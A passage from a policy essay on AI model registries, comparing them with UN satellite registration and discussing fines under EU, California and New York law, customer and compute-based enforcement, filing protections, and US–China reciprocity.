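Masson-Zwaan and colleagues propose instead that a country let a foreign company sell satellite services there only if the relevant launching State has registered the company's satellites. This could work well for commercial satellites, because operators like New Skies need access to many countries, and a few large markets could set the rule for all of them. It would not affect spy satellites, which don't need foreign customers.

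The rule would also punish a company for delays by its government or the UN. A fairer condition would at first require only a written promise from the government, and require the registration later. One government has already given a launch company such a promise for small satellites sharing a rocket.

### How large are the fines in AI laws?

AI laws give officials a power that UNOOSA lacks:

| Law | Maximum fine | Who faces it |
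|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Providers of general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developers |

The EU can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, for giving false or incomplete answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model. The fine could be as high as €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. California's fine covers violations such as missing documents and unreported incidents, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

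For the largest developers, the American fines are tiny. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The money matters even less if the company doesn't expect to be caught. A company that cares only about money will hide a model if

gain from hiding > chance of discovery × fine.

If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected cost of California's maximum fine is $100,000, and that of the €600 million fine is €60 million. Executives may also fear scandal or investor lawsuits, so these figures understate the deterrent. But the chance of discovering a secret internal model might be well below 10 percent. Raising that chance, for instance by protecting whistleblowers, could deter companies as much as raising the fine.

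Enforcement has only just begun. In the EU, the known steps are the AI Office's requests for information in August 2026 and the Commission's warning a month later that it could restrict or recall models. For a company with many European customers, losing that market could cost far more than a fine. California has been able to seek penalties since January 2026, but in November Ziosi and colleagues still described the state as just beginning implementation.

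### Can customers and cloud providers enforce registration?

Hadfield and colleagues propose banning individuals, companies and government agencies from using unregistered models, so a developer that failed to register would lose its lawful customers. The EU's chemicals law works similarly, under the slogan "no data, no market".

A ban on buying unregistered models is probably the strongest incentive to register a commercial model. Customers could check a registration number much more easily than a model's safety. But a hospital that buys scheduling software may not know which model is inside, and it would be unfair to punish the hospital for the developer's failure to register. The law could put the duty to check on whoever buys the model directly from the developer, and on online marketplaces that offer many models. An internal model has no customers, so the ban would need to cover the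 developer's own use too, and officials would have trouble detecting violations.

Requiring registration for **public contracts** is a milder version of the same idea, and a government could probably do it sooner. Companies already have to register in a federal database to win most US government contracts. Agencies could also require any frontier model they buy to be in the model registry.

The Anthropic dispute suggests that large developers can afford to refuse such conditions. Anthropic gave up federal business rather than drop two restrictions on military use, and its defense agreement was small for a company of its size. Registering would be a much smaller concession than the one the Pentagon wanted, so most companies would probably comply. But a company might hesitate if it thought officials would use the registry to punish it for something else. The only condition should therefore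 be that the company has filed.

A rule on **computing** could take effect earliest. If cloud providers had to refuse very large jobs from unregistered developers, a company would need to file before training a model, even one it never planned to release. A developer could still use its own chips or rent chips in a country without such a rule.

Requiring a registration number before a training run could turn a registry into a licensing system. If officials could delay the number for months, they could stop the run without having to say that it was unsafe. To prevent this, the registry would need to issue the number automatically when it received a complete form, and check the answers afterward.

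### Should filing bring legal protection?

Developers may fear that a filing will help someone sue them, much as governments fear that registration implies liability. The law could specify that registering a model is not an admission of fault and require officials to keep trade secrets confidential. California already exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from its public-records law. The EU also offers a small reward, since the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the voluntary code of practice when it sets a fine.

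American pilots who report an accidental violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI registry could likewise waive penalties for developers that correct mistaken entries before anyone asks. This would encourage corrections without excusing any harm their models caused.

Broad immunity would be a mistake. A company could disclose a dangerous test result in a long filing and later argue that the government had known about it and done nothing. Immunity could also produce too many filings. American banks are legally protected when they report suspicious transactions and penalized when they fail to, and they file millions of reports a year. Critics say that many are defensive and of little use to investigators. A registry that protected developers only for facts they had disclosed would similarly encourage them to file too much, burying a few important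 test results among thousands of pages.

### Why would the United States or China report its models?

An international AI register could copy the structure of satellite registration. Developers would file with their own governments, which would pass on part of each entry. Fines and pressure from customers could get developers to file, but no authority could fine the United States or China, so each would need its own reasons to take part.

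One reason states file is to improve their image. The United States filed first in 1962 partly to make its space program look open, and the Soviet Union followed five weeks later. A government that believed it was ahead in AI might also see an advantage in filing first, especially if it had to disclose only models already on sale.

Another incentive to file is the chance to learn about other countries' models. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, and assurance that models have passed suitable safety tests before release. A government that wanted such reports from abroad might have to provide them in return.

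Reciprocity works only if each side expects the other to be fairly honest. Suppose the United States would gain 10 points from a full list of China's frontier models and lose 6 by disclosing its own. The exchange is worthwhile if China lists everything. But if the United States expects China to omit half its models, and the listed ones are as informative as the rest, it can expect to gain only 5 points and lose 6.

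The real calculation is probably worse, because the models listed would be the less informative ones. Each government can already study the other's public models and download those with open weights, such as DeepSeek's. It would learn most from entries for unreleased and military models, which its rival would be least willing to list.

### What could mutual observation add?

States could admit that a satellite existed without giving away much, because the other side's radar could see it once it was in orbit. The closest equivalent in AI is a large data center. An international register could start with sites above, say, 200 MW, which both governments can watch from space. Each could compare the other's list with its own images and get some idea of how honest the other was before deciding whether to exchange anything about models. A false list of buildings would be a useful warning, though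 an honest one would not prove that a later list of training runs was honest.

Governments could also exchange filings on the same day and stop if the other side stopped. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, required the two countries to exchange data twice a year and allowed inspections. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States stopped sending this data the next month, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Reciprocity gave both sides a reason to file for more than a decade, but the exchange ended after their relations collapsed over Ukraine. An AI register would face the same risk, with much weaker means of inspection.

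The voluntary Hague Code of Conduct is a less demanding precedent. Its members notify one another before launching rockets, and some governments told UNOOSA that they handle satellite registration alongside their commitments under the code. A similar advance notice for AI might give only the developer's name and the month in which it expects to release a major model.

### The skeptics' case

Skeptics can argue that a common register would contain only what everyone already knew, because governments would list commercial models, leave out secret ones and take credit for transparency. The register might even do harm if each side concluded from the computation figures that it was falling behind and had to build faster. It could also take a long time to negotiate, since the Registration Convention entered into force almost fifteen years after the UN's 1961 resolution.

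The last objection is the weakest, because states began filing within two months of the resolution, long before there was a treaty. A voluntary AI register could also start quickly. The risk of a race is a good reason to keep computation figures out of the shared entry. But the skeptics are probably right about secret models, because neither government has an obvious reason to list them or a way to show that the other had left one out.

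A register of commercial models could still be useful to the many countries that have no frontier developers. They could use it to find out whom to contact after an incident, and they might not need permission from the US or China to build it. American companies already have to notify the EU about their most capable models if they sell them there, whatever the US government thinks of the AI Act. Other countries could require the same notice as a condition of market access, accept one another's forms and combine their lists. This would reverse Masson-Zwaan and her colleagues' proposal, because companies would file with the countries where they sell, without waiting for their own governments to act. The combined list would cover both American and Chinese models sold in those countries, but not models that companies or governments used only at home.
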